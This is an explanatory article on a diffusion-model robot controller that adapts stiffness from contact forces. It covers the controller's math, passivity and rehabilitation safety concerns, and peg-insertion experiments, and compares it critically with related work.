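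The network combines the pose and wrench tokens through *cross-attention*. For each pose token, it calculates how relevant each wrench token is and mixes in their information in proportion to that relevance. *Self-attention* does the same among the tokens of a single sequence. Geiger and colleagues chose this design because a contact can have delayed effects. For example, a bump against an edge may show up in the force first and in the motion slightly later, and attention can link the two moments.

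The chosen network has four attention heads, which make four such comparisons in parallel, and six layers, which repeat the processing one after another. A small final network then predicts the noise in each pose's position and orientation as seven numbers.

The team tried eight versions, with 512 or 1,024 hidden dimensions, four or eight heads, and four or six layers. The results hardly differed, with average position errors from 0.989 to 1.057 mm and average errors in the angle of rotation from 0.224 to 0.307 degrees. Doubling the hidden dimension while keeping the other settings fixed lowered the angle error in three of four comparisons, but it lowered the position error in two and raised it in two. The team picked one of the smaller versions because the network has to keep up with a robot in contact. The narrow range of errors suggests that a larger network of the same kind would be little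 more accurate on these data.

### Noise for rotations

Positions are easy to perturb, because adding 2 cm to a height gives another valid height. Orientations are harder, because the robot's controller stores each one as a *unit quaternion*, four numbers whose squares must add up to 1. For a turn by an angle θ, the first number is cos(θ/2), and the other three are the direction of the axis multiplied by sin(θ/2). No turn is (1, 0, 0, 0), and a quarter turn about the vertical axis is (0.707, 0, 0, 0.707).

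Adding ordinary noise to these four numbers makes their squares no longer add up to 1, so the result no longer describes a rotation. Averaging causes the same problem. The average of the two quaternions above is (0.854, 0, 0, 0.354), whose squares add up to 0.854.

Geiger and colleagues therefore use *spherical linear interpolation*, or SLERP, a method from computer animation. Unit quaternions form the surface of a sphere in four dimensions, and SLERP moves along that surface from one to the other by the shortest route. For a fraction μ of the way from A to B, the formula is

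SLERP = [sin((1 − μ)Ω) ÷ sin Ω] × A + [sin(μΩ) ÷ sin Ω] × B

where Ω is the angle between A and B on the sphere. Halfway between no turn and a quarter turn, it gives (0.924, 0, 0, 0.383), which is a turn of exactly 45 degrees. In training, A is the commanded orientation and B the actual one, so moving along the route adds a controlled amount of rotational displacement, much as β does for position.

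Averaging the numbers and rescaling the result so that the squares add up to 1 again would take less computation than SLERP. The two methods give the same answer at the halfway point, but a quarter of the way along, averaging gives a turn of 21.6 degrees and SLERP gives 22.5. This small gap shrinks further for the slight rotations that contact usually causes. The practical benefit of SLERP may therefore be modest, but it makes every step valid and evenly spaced. Geiger and colleagues believe theirs is the first physically consistent way of scheduling rotational noise in robotics.

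### How accurate is the reconstruction?

The team set its accuracy targets by rule of thumb, from earlier contact experiments. It split the rotation error into two parts, the error in how far the hand had turned and the error in the axis it had turned about. The chosen network met all the targets comfortably:

| | Position | Angle of rotation | Axis of rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable error | 2 mm | 2.8° | 2.8° |
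| Trained on obstacle data | 0.994 mm | 0.249° | 0.003° |
| Trained on obstacle and therapy data | 0.883 mm | 0.233° | 0.002° |

At the robot's starting stiffness of 800 N/m, the average position error of 0.994 mm changes the force of the virtual spring by about 0.8 newtons. The average rotation error of 0.249 degrees changes its moment by about 0.65 newton-metres. Both changes are too small for the controller to respond to, since it ignores contact forces below 1 newton and moments below 1 newton-metre. A millimetre of error matters more in a light touch, because the estimate could be off by half if the true gap is only 2 mm.

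Adding the therapy recordings cut the position error by 11%. Geiger and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works across different tasks and tools, since a prosthetic hand weighs and moves differently from the light tool on the obstacle course. That is plausible, but if the new error is an average over test data from both sets, it could be lower simply because arm movements are easier to reconstruct than collisions with obstacles. Separate errors for each set would show which explanation is right.

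It would also be useful to compare the network with the spring calculation from the box example. If the stiffness during recording is known, dividing the force by it gives a rough estimate of the gap without any learning. The errors in the table don't show how much the network improves on this estimate. The network should help most during fast or changing contact, and the size of that benefit would be good evidence of whether the task needs a diffusion model.

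The figures also come only from tests with obstacles and healthy arms. After a stroke, an arm may stiffen suddenly or pull in an unintended direction, and no one has measured how well the model reconstructs the commanded path in those cases. Even a perfect reconstruction would only recover what the operator commanded, which may not have been good therapy.

### Other generative models for robots

Roboticists first used diffusion mainly to generate motion. In Diffusion Policy, which Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model starts from random noise and, conditioned on camera images, removes the noise until a short sequence of robot movements remains. This works well for tasks with several acceptable solutions, such as pushing a block around either side of an obstacle, because the model can generate one of them. Later systems use related methods, including flow matching and large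 Transformers.

Geiger and colleagues argue that such systems handle contact only indirectly. The model outputs a path, and a conventional controller follows it with fixed settings. Engineers can lower those settings to make the robot gentler, which may protect the hardware, but the robot is then equally soft throughout the task.

An older approach to learning from demonstration adjusts stiffness by fitting a statistical model to repeated demonstrations. It makes the robot stiff where the demonstrations agree closely and soft where they vary, on the assumption that people take care over the parts of a movement that matter. Geiger and colleagues accept that this works for structured tasks with consistent geometry, but the variation among old demonstrations contains no information about an obstacle that was absent during recording. Their own model instead responds to the wrench at the moment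 of contact.

The most similar system is the Adaptive Compliance Policy, the camera-and-force system that Yifan Hou and colleagues published in 2025. It learns from people who guide a yielding robot arm directly. Like the MIT model, it predicts a pose that would account for the contact force. But its robot then moves towards this "virtual target pose", so the prediction creates the force, whereas in the MIT system the predicted path only changes the stiffness.

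Each design has advantages for a robot that holds someone's arm. If the Adaptive Compliance Policy predicts a bad target, the robot pulls towards it. A bad sZFT cannot redirect the robot, although it can make the robot too soft to hold the arm up, or too stiff. A system with cameras, however, can react to an obstacle before touching it and change where it is going. The MIT model can react only after contact produces a force, and it cannot correct a badly chosen path. If a patient reaches for a cup on the left while the programmed path leads to the right, the robot can yield, but it will not help with the new reach.

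*TacDiffusion* (Wu, 2025) describes a third arrangement, a diffusion model that works with forces. It learned from demonstrations of one task and succeeded in 95.7% of attempts at new high-precision tasks without further training. Like the MIT model, it learns physical interaction from limited data and applies it to unfamiliar tasks. Diffusion models denoise repeatedly, which is too slow for a robot's control loop, so Wu used a filter to bridge the difference in speed, and this improved the success rate by 9.15%. The MIT design eases the same problem by letting the impedance controller keep following its programmed path with the latest available stiffness while the model computes the next estimate.

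## How does the robot decide when to be firm or soft, and is that safe?

While the robot follows its programmed path (the ZFT), the controller uses the diffusion model's estimate (the sZFT) to calculate how much to soften the virtual spring along each axis.

Geiger and colleagues start from a high stiffness, K_max, and subtract from it, so the robot can become softer than K_max but never stiffer. They set K_max at 800 N/m and 150 N·m/rad because tasks such as pressing one part into another need a spring that can store a lot of energy.

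### The stiffness reduction

Stretching a spring of stiffness k by a distance e stores an energy of ½ke². A constant force f acting over the same distance does an amount of work equal to fe. Geiger and colleagues set the two equal and solve for the stiffness:

k* = 2fe ÷ e²

Here e is the gap between the robot's hand and the estimated command, and f is the measured contact force. The controller applies the formula to each axis separately and subtracts k* from the stiffness. For example, a force of 4 newtons and a gap of 2 cm give k* = 2 × 4 ÷ 0.02 = 400 N/m, which would lower the stiffness from 800 to 400 N/m.

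For an ideal spring, where f = ke, the formula gives k* = 2k, twice the correct stiffness. This happens because the work term treats the force as constant over the whole displacement, while a spring's force grows from zero and averages half its final value. So k* is better understood as a rule for how much to soften the robot than as a measurement of the contact's stiffness.

When the hand is at rest, a perfect reconstruction of the contact force would reduce the robot's stiffness to zero, however large the force. The robot also had a stiffness of 800 N/m during the recordings, so steady contact would give f = 800e and k* = 1,600 N/m, which is more than the 800 N/m it is subtracted from. Without the factor of 2, k* would be 800 N/m and the result would still be zero. This may help explain why the robot failed at both tasks when the team applied the reduction equally in all directions. When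 the hand moves, damping and inertia also affect the force, and the result is harder to predict.

The controller ignores forces below 1 newton and moments below 1 newton-metre, thresholds that Geiger and colleagues matched to their sensor's noise. If the contact force pushes the hand back towards the estimated command, k* is negative and the controller replaces it with zero. It also keeps the final stiffness between zero and K_max. To prevent oscillation, it subtracts a multiple of the hand's velocity from the gap. It includes a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero. It handles rotations the same way, using moments and angles instead of forces and distances.

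In one recording, the stiffness along one axis fell to 600 N/m while the robot was inserting a star-shaped peg, even though the force was only about 0.5 newtons, below the threshold. The controller calculates over a sliding window of 80 milliseconds, so the stiffness may have reflected slightly earlier readings.

### Directional adaptation

A robot that softens equally in all directions may be too weak to finish its task. At an obstacle, its hand may simply stop. Geiger and colleagues therefore reduce the stiffness by different amounts along different axes:

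k = K_max − (1 − |e_i| ÷ ‖e‖) × k*

The subscript i stands for one of the three axes, and ‖e‖ is the total length of the gap. If most of the gap lies along one axis, |e_i| ÷ ‖e‖ is close to 1 for that axis, and the robot keeps nearly all its stiffness along it. That axis counts as the direction of the intended movement because the estimated command is furthest from the hand in that direction.

Suppose the hand is at rest with a gap of 2 cm along x, 0.5 cm along y and 4 cm along z. The total length is √(2² + 0.5² + 4²) = 4.5 cm. Ignoring the small constants, the calculation gives:

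| Axis | Gap | Force | k* | Share of gap | Final stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 cm | 4 N | 400 N/m | 0.44 | 578 N/m |
| y | 0.5 cm | 1.5 N | 600 N/m | 0.11 | 267 N/m |
| z | 4 cm | 10 N | 500 N/m | 0.89 | 744 N/m |

Along x, for instance, the final stiffness is 800 − (1 − 2 ÷ 4.5) × 400 = 578 N/m.

The robot softens most along y, where the force is smallest, and stays almost fully stiff along z, where the force is largest. This suits an obstacle course because, if the operator would have been pushing mainly along z, the robot keeps pushing that way but yields sideways, so it can slide past whatever it has hit.

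### What therapy would need instead

Therapy needs almost the reverse. Geiger and colleagues suggest a variant in which the robot would stay firm against sideways drift and adjust its stiffness along the intended movement to the patient's ability. They say the rest of the system can stay the same, but they describe the new directional rule only in words.

The simplest change would be to multiply k* by the share of the gap instead of by one minus that share. In the worked example, this would give stiffnesses of 622, 733 and 356 N/m along x, y and z. The robot would be firm to the sides and soft along the main direction, as therapy seems to require.

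However, this rule would soften the robot at the wrong time. The reduction k* grows with the force, and during a lift the force is greatest when the patient contributes least. Suppose z is vertical and the 10 newtons are the weight of an arm that the patient is failing to lift. The spring stretches 1.3 cm under that weight at 744 N/m and 2.8 cm at 356 N/m, so the arm sags further just when the patient needs support.

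A capable patient would have the opposite problem. If the arm keeps up with the robot and the forces stay below 1 newton, the controller leaves the stiffness at 800 N/m. This does no harm while the arm is exactly on the path, but the robot would resist any departure with 8 newtons per centimetre, roughly four to seven times the stiffness in the MIT-MANUS and Pneu-WREX experiments.

A therapy rule probably has to change more than the directional step. It could check whether the arm is lagging behind the movement or pushing ahead of it, and soften only when the arm is ahead. It would also need to reduce help over time, as the forgetting factor does in assist-as-needed control.

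The fixed axes are also an obstacle when the arm moves diagonally, as when a hand travels forwards and upwards from a table to the mouth. If that movement lies halfway between the x and z axes, the gap is split equally between them. When the two stiffnesses are equal, the robot is equally stiff in every direction between those axes, so it cannot be soft along the movement and firm across it. The controller would have to turn its axes to follow the path, which couples the stiffness along x to the stiffness along z. Geiger and colleagues list coupled stiffness as future work for complex assembly, but diagonal arm movements would need it too.

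### Why raising the stiffness can add energy

MIT News says that the robot "safely adjusts assistance". One established way to test part of that claim is to check whether the controller is passive, meaning that it never adds energy of its own to a contact.

Suppose a patient's hand is 5 cm off the programmed path and the robot's stiffness is 200 N/m. The virtual spring holds ½ × 200 × 0.05² = 0.25 joules and pulls with 10 newtons. If the controller raises the stiffness to 800 N/m while the hand stays there, the spring holds 1 joule and pulls with 40 newtons. The patient did not supply the extra 0.75 joules, which is enough to lift a 1 kg bag almost 8 cm. The robot's motors deliver that energy when the hand returns to the path.

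Lowering the stiffness removes stored energy. But if the controller softens while the arm moves away and stiffens before it comes back, it adds energy on every cycle. This energy can drive an oscillation unless damping removes it fast enough.

Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that although their controller is passive while it lowers the stiffness, passivity is "not generally guaranteed" when the stiffness rises back towards the baseline. A robot that has softened during contact must stiffen again afterwards, but this adds no energy if the hand is already back on the path, and little if the hand is close.

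The 1-newton threshold could make matters worse, because a hand can drift several centimetres along an axis with almost no stiffness while the force stays below 1 newton. If the controller then treated the low force as the end of contact and restored 800 N/m at once, the robot would pull a hand 5 cm off the path with a force of 40 newtons. A limit on how fast the stiffness can rise would prevent this jump, but the published algorithm does not include one.

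Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, give a condition that sets such a limit. For one direction and a constant inertia, it is

½ × rate of stiffness increase × displacement² ≤ damping × velocity²

The left side is the power that the rising stiffness adds, and the right side is the power that the damper removes. Both displacement and velocity are relative to the moving target. With a damping of 40 newton-seconds per metre, a velocity of 0.1 m/s and a displacement of 5 cm, the stiffness may rise by at most 320 N/m per second. Going from 200 to 800 N/m would take almost two seconds.

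If the hand is not moving relative to the target, the right side is zero and the stiffness is not allowed to rise. This is awkward for therapy because a tired patient whose arm hangs steadily below the target needs a firmer robot. Under strict passivity, the robot can become firmer only if it has saved energy from elsewhere.

Strict passivity may be more than a therapy robot needs. In *Ultimate Passivity*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) say it is sufficient for stability but conservative, sacrificing performance, and they propose a looser condition that limits the energy in the long run. The vertical attachment for MIT-MANUS wasn't passive but stayed stable in contact with human arms, so the lack of a passivity guarantee doesn't show that the MIT robot is unstable. Passivity alone also doesn't protect a patient, because a passive robot with a fixed stiffness of 800 N/m pulls with 80 newtons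 on a hand 10 cm off the path.

### Ways to limit the energy

Geiger and colleagues suggest combining their controller with earlier work on passive impedance shaping. *Shaping Impedances to Comply With Constrained Task Dynamics* (Lachner, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2022) considers a robot performing several tasks at once, whose stiffness and damping may have to change when the tasks conflict. The paper's algorithm makes these changes according to the robot's inertia, which varies as its joints move, and includes a matching way to set the damping. In experiments on a real robot, the algorithm preserved passivity and improved control of the hand's movement.

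That makes the suggestion plausible, but it still might not work here. The robot's inertia changes in a way a mechanical model can predict, whereas the new controller changes stiffness in response to a neural network's estimate of contact. The combined system would have to remain passive even when that estimate jumps or is wrong. *Learning Variable Impedance Skills from Demonstrations with Passivity Guarantee* (2023) is more encouraging because it combines a passivity guarantee with stiffness learned from people.

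Another common remedy is an *energy tank*, a running total of energy in the controller's software. The tank fills as damping removes energy from the movement, and the controller draws on it whenever it raises the stiffness. With 2 joules in the tank, the robot could make two of the 0.75-joule increases above but would have only 0.5 joules left, too little for the third. According to Dinc and colleagues, the drawbacks are that switching can make the robot jitter, engineers have to tune the starting amount and the limits, and an empty tank blocks any further increase that needs energy. In therapy, the robot might then be unable to give more support near the end of a session, when the patient is tired.

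Dinc and colleagues propose a controller that needs no energy tank. It changes the robot's apparent inertia, or how heavy its hand feels, as well as its stiffness. At a given speed, a lighter hand has less kinetic energy, which can offset the energy a stiffer spring adds. At every moment, the controller calculates the changes in stiffness and inertia that are closest to the desired ones and still meet the passivity condition. On a seven-jointed robot that people pushed around, it followed the desired stiffness more closely than an energy tank did. But the method needs an accurate model of the robot and a measurement of the outside force. It also cannot help with an arm that hangs still, because a motionless hand has no kinetic energy to reduce.

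Before the diffusion project, Lachner worked on limiting a robot's total energy. In *Energy budgets for coordinate invariant robot control in physical human–robot interaction*, Lachner, Allmendinger and colleagues (2021) consider two dangers, that a moving robot hits a person or clamps them against something. They argue that the usual certification process does not guarantee safety in either case, because nobody can predict every risk in an unstructured setting. Their controller has a single energy budget and adjusts its settings to stay within it.

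The budget covers both dangers because each involves a different kind of energy. According to Lachner's project page, *Energy-aware robot control in physical human-robot interaction* (2022), the virtual spring's energy first turns into energy of motion, which a collision passes on to the person. In a slow clamp, the robot barely moves, so only the spring's energy matters. Energy is also a more practical safety measure than speed because it doesn't depend on the coordinates engineers choose. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) also stress the role of energy in their analysis of ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work alongside people.

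An energy limit can conflict with lifting an arm, though. If the spring is limited to 1 joule, its maximum stiffness is 2 ÷ e², where e is how far the arm is behind its target in metres. This allows 800 N/m and a pull of 40 newtons at 5 cm, but only 200 N/m and 20 newtons at 10 cm. The robot therefore gets weaker as the arm falls further behind, which is right for a trapped hand but wrong for a limp arm, which needed about 40 newtons of lift in the Pneu-WREX experiments. A separate lifting force, like the one Pneu-WREX learned, would ease the conflict, but engineers would have to limit its energy too.

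For the obstacle course, Geiger and colleagues set simpler limits to protect their equipment. The robot stopped if its hand moved faster than 0.24 m/s or the contact force exceeded 20 newtons. A therapy robot with the same force limit might stop whenever a patient relaxed.

### Weak arms, spasms and sensor faults

*Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) identifies excessive forces on soft tissue and on muscles and joints as the most relevant hazards. A patient may be strapped to the robot for a whole session, whereas a factory worker who bumps into a robot can usually step away. A patient's condition can also alter pain perception, so they may not notice or report a problem.

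Robots that hold only the hand, as the MIT robot does, leave the elbow and shoulder free and can lead the arm into an unnatural movement, which may overload a joint. The force sensor is at the end of the robot and measures the force passing through the hand. The same 10 newtons there can load the shoulder quite differently depending on how the arm is bent, and neither the diffusion model nor the stiffness formula receives any information about the arm's posture.

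A weak arm can fall if the robot softens too much. The published algorithm allows stiffness to reach zero, and the controller sets the damping along each axis in proportion to the stiffness. If an axis lost all its stiffness, it would also lose its damping, and the controller would do nothing to slow the arm's fall along that axis. A minimum stiffness and a separate minimum damping would be simple protections.

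Spasticity creates a different danger because, after a stroke, some muscles tighten involuntarily, especially when a movement stretches them quickly. If a spasm pulls the hand 5 cm off the path in the direction where the published rule keeps stiffness at 744 N/m, the robot pulls the hand back with 37 newtons. A limp arm could produce a similar force and gap, but it would need support, whereas holding firm against a spasm could hurt the patient. The speed of the change might help distinguish the two, since a spasm can start suddenly while a tired arm usually sinks gradually. But a hand moving at 0.24 m/s travels almost 2 cm during one 80-millisecond window.

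*Fuzzy Logic-Based Risk Assessment of a Parallel Robot* examines a robot for the elbow and wrist. The hazards it lists include sudden spasms, settings that don't suit the patient, movements beyond the patient's range and a crushed arm after a power failure. It calls for a robot that can withstand spasms and still let staff remove the patient's arm easily. A softer spring helps with some of these hazards, but a robot following the wrong path can still slowly move an arm beyond its range.

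Sensor faults affect the MIT controller directly because the force reading enters both the diffusion model and the stiffness formula. With a gap of 1 cm, a false reading of 3 newtons gives k* = 600 N/m and could remove most of the stiffness along that axis. The 600-gram prosthetic hand from the therapy recordings weighs almost 6 newtons, so the software has to subtract its weight correctly at every angle, or the weight will register as contact. If the sensor died and read zero, the force would appear to be below the threshold, and the robot could return to full stiffness while holding a displaced arm. *Robot-Aided Systems for Improving the Assessment of Upper Limb Spasticity* warns that even a minor malfunction could do irreversible damage.

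The therapy recordings came from healthy adults, so unfamiliar movements add to the uncertainty. A bad estimate cannot push the stiffness below zero or above K_max, but either extreme can be dangerous for a patient. A therapist might also want a lower K_max for a fragile arm, but Geiger and colleagues have not yet studied how the model performs when the baseline stiffness differs from the one in the recordings.

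### What the safety standard asks

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published its standard for rehabilitation robots, IEC 80601-2-78, in 2019. The amended version, IEC (2024), sets minimum safety requirements for medical robots that physically interact with impaired patients to support their movement. It explicitly covers impedance control, and its examples include robot arms for the upper limbs.

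The standard builds on the general rules for medical electrical equipment. Manufacturers have to follow a risk management process and address mechanical hazards, hazardous outputs, faults, software and alarms. They also have to consider how therapists and patients will use the machine, and the standard gives guidance on *situation awareness*, meaning whether people understand what the robot is doing. This is a particular concern when a robot changes its own stiffness, because a therapist can't tell how stiff the robot is by watching the arm.

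IEC also distinguishes two kinds of stop. A person triggers an emergency stop as a last resort, and the robot must not restart automatically afterwards. A protective stop allows an automatic restart. For a robot that holds an arm, the state after a stop matters as much as the stop, because the arm may drop if the motors go limp, and locked motors may trap an arm in spasm.

In the European Union, a manufacturer must show that a rehabilitation robot is safe before selling it, and usually relies on safety standards. Bessler and colleagues found that these standards gave developers little help with the actual tests. Developers lacked reliable ways to measure forces on skin and joints, and agreed limits for those forces. Limits for industrial robots are only a partial substitute, because therapy involves long, repeated contact with vulnerable people. *Standardized Testing and Quantitative Safety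 Assessment for Upper Limb Rehabilitation Robots* proposes an evaluation framework for arm robots that uses a bionic test platform.

A draft revision of the standard, IEC (2026), defines a device as a rehabilitation robot only if at least one of its functions has some autonomy. The definition includes robots that hold a patient's hand or arm at one end. A therapy robot that sets its own stiffness would very likely qualify. Neither MIT's announcement nor the paper by Geiger and colleagues reports an assessment against the existing standard.

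## What did the published robot experiments show?

Geiger and colleagues tested their controller on a robot that slid its hand along a table and over three obstacles, and pushed pegs into close-fitting holes. The controller completed both tasks with the same settings, and on the two difficult pegs it beat every fixed stiffness the team tried.

### The set-up

The team used the single KUKA arm with its wrench sensor and no camera. The controller sent new torques to the joints every 5 milliseconds, while KUKA's software compensated for the arm's weight and the forces caused by its motion. Neither the diffusion model nor the controller received the shape or position of anything the robot touched.

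The team printed the test pieces in plastic on a desktop 3D printer. The nominal gap between peg and hole was 0.14 mm for the square peg and 0.20 mm for the cylinder and the star. Geiger and colleagues put the printer's error at about 0.1 mm, which could use up most of the gap or nearly double it. Because the true tightness of each fit is uncertain, the results are hard to compare with those of other laboratories. The uncertainty matters less for comparing controllers on the same pieces.

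### The obstacle course

For the obstacle course, the team shifted the hand-taught path downwards so that the robot pressed on the table throughout.

With the stiffness fixed at 800 N/m and 150 N·m/rad, the robot failed at the first obstacle. Its hand stopped while the target moved on, which stretched the virtual spring. When the hand came free, the spring flung it forward faster than the speed limit of 0.24 m/s. The contact force had reached 15 N. At 800 N/m, that corresponds to a stretch of 1.9 cm and a stored energy of 0.14 J, enough to accelerate a 3 kg mass to about 0.3 m/s if nothing slows it down.

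With the adaptive controller, the robot crossed all three obstacles and stayed within the limits on speed and force, though the contact force again peaked at 15 newtons. At that peak, the stiffness was near 600 N/m vertically and near 400 N/m along the y axis, where the force was only 4 newtons. Later in the run, a vertical force of just 2 newtons brought the vertical stiffness down to about 200 N/m. The controller therefore reduced stiffness according to direction as well as force, as the team intended.

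The course is more a demonstration than a measurement. Geiger and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran on it, and they compare the adaptive controller with only one fixed setting, the stiffest. The robot might also have crossed with a softer fixed setting. The model had also trained on recordings of an operator steering the robot through the same task, so the course does little to test how it handles unfamiliar contacts.

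### Peg insertion

The peg experiment is better evidence, because the training data contained no pegs and the team counted successes. For each peg, the team built the path from three hand-guided poses: the start, first contact with the hole, and full insertion. They then lowered the final target so that the virtual spring would keep pulling the peg down.

The researchers deliberately left the robot's path crude. The peg met the hole at a tilt, and the edges of the square and star pegs did not line up with the hole. A robot that follows such a path rigidly wedges the peg against the rim. To get the peg in, the robot has to keep pushing down while contact with the hole turns and straightens the peg.

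Each controller had 30 attempts with each peg, and only complete insertion counted as success:

| Controller | Stiffness | Cylinder | Square | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Up to 800 N/m and 150 N·m/rad | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fixed, high | 800 N/m, 150 N·m/rad | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Fixed, medium | 400 N/m, 50 N·m/rad | 30 | 13 | 5 |
| Fixed, low | 200 N/m, 7 N·m/rad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, hand-tuned | 800 N/m vertically, 400 N/m sideways; 5 N·m/rad about the vertical axis, 100 N·m/rad about the other two | 30 | 26 | 21 |

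The cylindrical peg is a poor test for comparing the controllers because it fits at any angle of rotation about its own axis. The low setting still failed with it because the robot was too weak to turn the peg upright.

The paper's opening summary compares the adaptive controller only with the high fixed setting, which makes the gap look enormous (100% against 0% for the star). The hand-tuned setting is a fairer comparison, because an engineer with this job would tune the robot. An experienced programmer found that setting after trying 15 combinations, and it inserted 70% of the star pegs. It was a compromise for all three pegs, so separate settings for the square and the star might have done better, but they would have required more tuning. The team's project page describes uniform stiffness as failing throughout, which is an overstatement, since the medium setting inserted 48 of 90 pegs.

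The hand-tuned setting leaves the robot almost free to twist about the vertical axis, so the peg can turn until its edges line up with the hole's. The adaptive controller reached much the same solution by itself. In a recorded star insertion, its stiffness about the vertical axis fell to zero between 8 and 12 seconds into the run. Then, from about 11 to 17 seconds, the controller let the robot yield about one horizontal axis while keeping it stiff about the other. A fixed setting cannot change partway through an insertion, which may be why the adaptive controller inserted nine more star pegs.

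### Removing parts of the controller

To find out which parts mattered, the team ran two *ablations*, experiments that remove one component and keep the rest.

One version of the controller still used the diffusion model's estimated path (the sZFT) but softened the robot equally in every direction. The robot got stuck on the obstacle course and inserted no pegs, which was worse than with the stiff fixed controller, which inserted the cylinder every time.

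In the other, the team removed the diffusion model and calculated the directions from the programmed path (the ZFT). On the obstacle course, the robot exceeded its safety limits and stopped. The robot inserted the cylinder in all 30 attempts but never inserted the square or the star. So the directional rule needs a better reference than the programmed path, and the model's estimate was good enough.

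Neither ablation shows that the estimate has to come from a diffusion model, because the team did not try replacing the model with a simple spring calculation, force divided by stiffness. In the earlier example with forces of 4, 1.5 and 10 newtons along x, y and z, this calculation would give final stiffnesses of 0, 0 and about 670 N/m, so the robot would be stiff only in the direction of the main push. That may or may not be enough to insert a star peg. Geiger and colleagues propose comparing their network with other kinds of neural network, but that would not test whether the spring calculation is enough.

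The model's success with pegs that were not in its training data is impressive but limited. It learned how contact force relates to the virtual spring's stretch, not how to insert a peg. That relation is much the same at a ramp as at the rim of a hole, and the hand-taught path supplied the rest of the skill. The method is still useful, because an engineer could set up a new task by recording three poses instead of collecting new training data.

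### How much do 30 successes prove?

A perfect score in 30 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 100% for the robot's true success rate. A robot that fails 11.6% of the time would still complete about one in 40 sets of 30 attempts without a failure. Pooling all 90 insertions raises the lower bound to 96%, but this assumes the three pegs are equally difficult, which they plainly aren't.

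The advantage over hand-tuning is clear only for the star peg, where a difference of 30 successes to 21 would be very unlikely if the two controllers were equally good (p = 0.002 by Fisher's exact test). The difference for the square peg, 30 to 26, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

These calculations generously treat the trials as independent samples of the task. The robot followed the same path to the same hole each time, so the trials mainly measure how repeatable the result is in one set-up. There must have been some variation between attempts, because the fixed controllers had scores like 13 out of 30, but conditions in a factory or clinic would vary far more.

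The controller could handle an offset between the path and the hole of about 3 mm, or 1 mm for the star. It cannot search for a hole further away because it changes only the stiffness, not the path. The controller received no coordinates for the hole, but it did have some information about the location, because a person had already guided the arm there and recorded the pose.

### Comparison with other learned controllers

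The experiments include no comparison with another learned controller. Results from other laboratories allow a rough one, although the robots, pegs and starting errors all differ.

Other robots have achieved much tighter fits than the MIT system. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a controller by trial and error entirely in simulation. It inserts pegs of several shapes with a nominal clearance of 0.02 mm, which is seven to ten times tighter than the MIT fits. A version trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 95% of attempts across eight new real-world tasks. The same system scored 20 out of 20 on the peg test of ManipulationNet, a shared benchmark. The test allows people to help with parts of the task, but the robot did the inserting by itself. Ma and colleagues give their robot a calibrated hole position. The robot then uses the forces at its fingertips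 to correct its movement, which the MIT controller cannot do.

*SI-Diff* (Liu, Oparnica and colleagues, 2026) compares its controller directly with TacDiffusion, the earlier diffusion model that works with forces. The SI-Diff controller can start with the peg up to 5 mm off, versus 2 mm for TacDiffusion, because it has learned to search for the hole by moving the peg around. The MIT figures of 1 to 3 mm are similar, but nobody can rank the three systems without a shared test.

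*VIDP* (2026) describes a diffusion model that generates both the motion and the stiffness. In 20 peg insertions per method, the model succeeded 80% of the time, as did a version with a fixed high stiffness. A version with a fixed low stiffness succeeded 15% of the time. Varying the stiffness did help in fitting a band around pulleys, where the diffusion model succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 35% for the stiff version and 40% for the soft one.

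High stiffness most likely did so well there and so badly at MIT because the paths differed. According to *VIDP*, insertion needs precise tracking of the commanded pose, which a stiff robot provides. That works if the commanded pose is right, but the MIT path brings in a misaligned peg, and a stiff robot tracks that error precisely. The stiff controller's 0 out of 30 with the star therefore reflects the crude path as much as any general weakness of fixed stiffness. Geiger and colleagues present the method as an option for places without reliable geometric information, not as a replacement for a carefully engineered assembly line.

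Counting insertions also leaves out how hard the robot pushed. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) similarly argues that task success alone cannot show whether a controller stayed within changing limits on force and stiffness. In the recorded star insertion, the torque reached 10 newton-metres, about what a 1 kg weight exerts at the end of a metre-long rod. That much torque might injure a person's wrist, even though a plastic peg can withstand it.

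### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

No outside laboratory appears to have published a replication as of early December 2026, although the code and the designs of the test pieces are public. The early robot experiments that Lachner mentioned to MIT News are part of the follow-up project in Munich, and he gave no figures for them.

Other robotics groups have begun to cite the method without testing it. Takahashi, Oishi and colleagues (2026) list it as related work in *Impedance Cloning*. They estimate an operator's stiffness and intended position from a demonstration and have the robot imitate both. They compare their approach with fixed stiffness and with the older method that derives stiffness from the variation between demonstrations.

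Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues (2026) object in *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* that controllers like MIT's start from a high stiffness and can only lower it. That suits a robot that should yield to an obstacle, but a robot unscrewing a tight cap has to overcome the resistance. If the baseline of 800 N/m is too low for the task, the MIT controller can't raise it.

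The alternative controller compares the robot's intended speed with its actual speed. If the robot stalls, the controller raises the stiffness only along the intended movement, keeps it raised while the robot advances, and lets it fall once the push is over. In tests with a bottle cap and a part that slides along a groove, this raised the success rate from 52% to 90%. The peak force in other directions was 61% lower than with a robot that was stiff in every direction.

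A robot that stiffens after a stall gives a patient who cannot finish a lift close to the help they need, but it could not determine from speed alone whether the arm is limp or in spasm.

### From a hole to a human arm

The peg results partly carry over to therapy. They show that a diffusion model can run alongside a real robot's control loop, that its estimates are good enough to guide the stiffness during contact, and that the robot can soften in one direction while pushing in another. A therapy robot of this design would need all three. The peg task also requires more precision, to within fractions of a millimetre, while an arm exercise can tolerate errors of a centimetre or two.

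In most other respects, a hole is easier for the robot to work with than a patient's arm. It is rigid and stays put, and when the robot yields, contact with the walls pushes the peg towards the right position. If the robot yields to an arm, the arm sags under its own weight or goes wherever its muscles take it, which is not necessarily a better position. An arm can also start moving on its own. Geiger and colleagues considered their 80-millisecond window short enough for estimating stiffness because their tasks were not very dynamic, but a patient who jerks or suddenly relaxes may make the task more dynamic.

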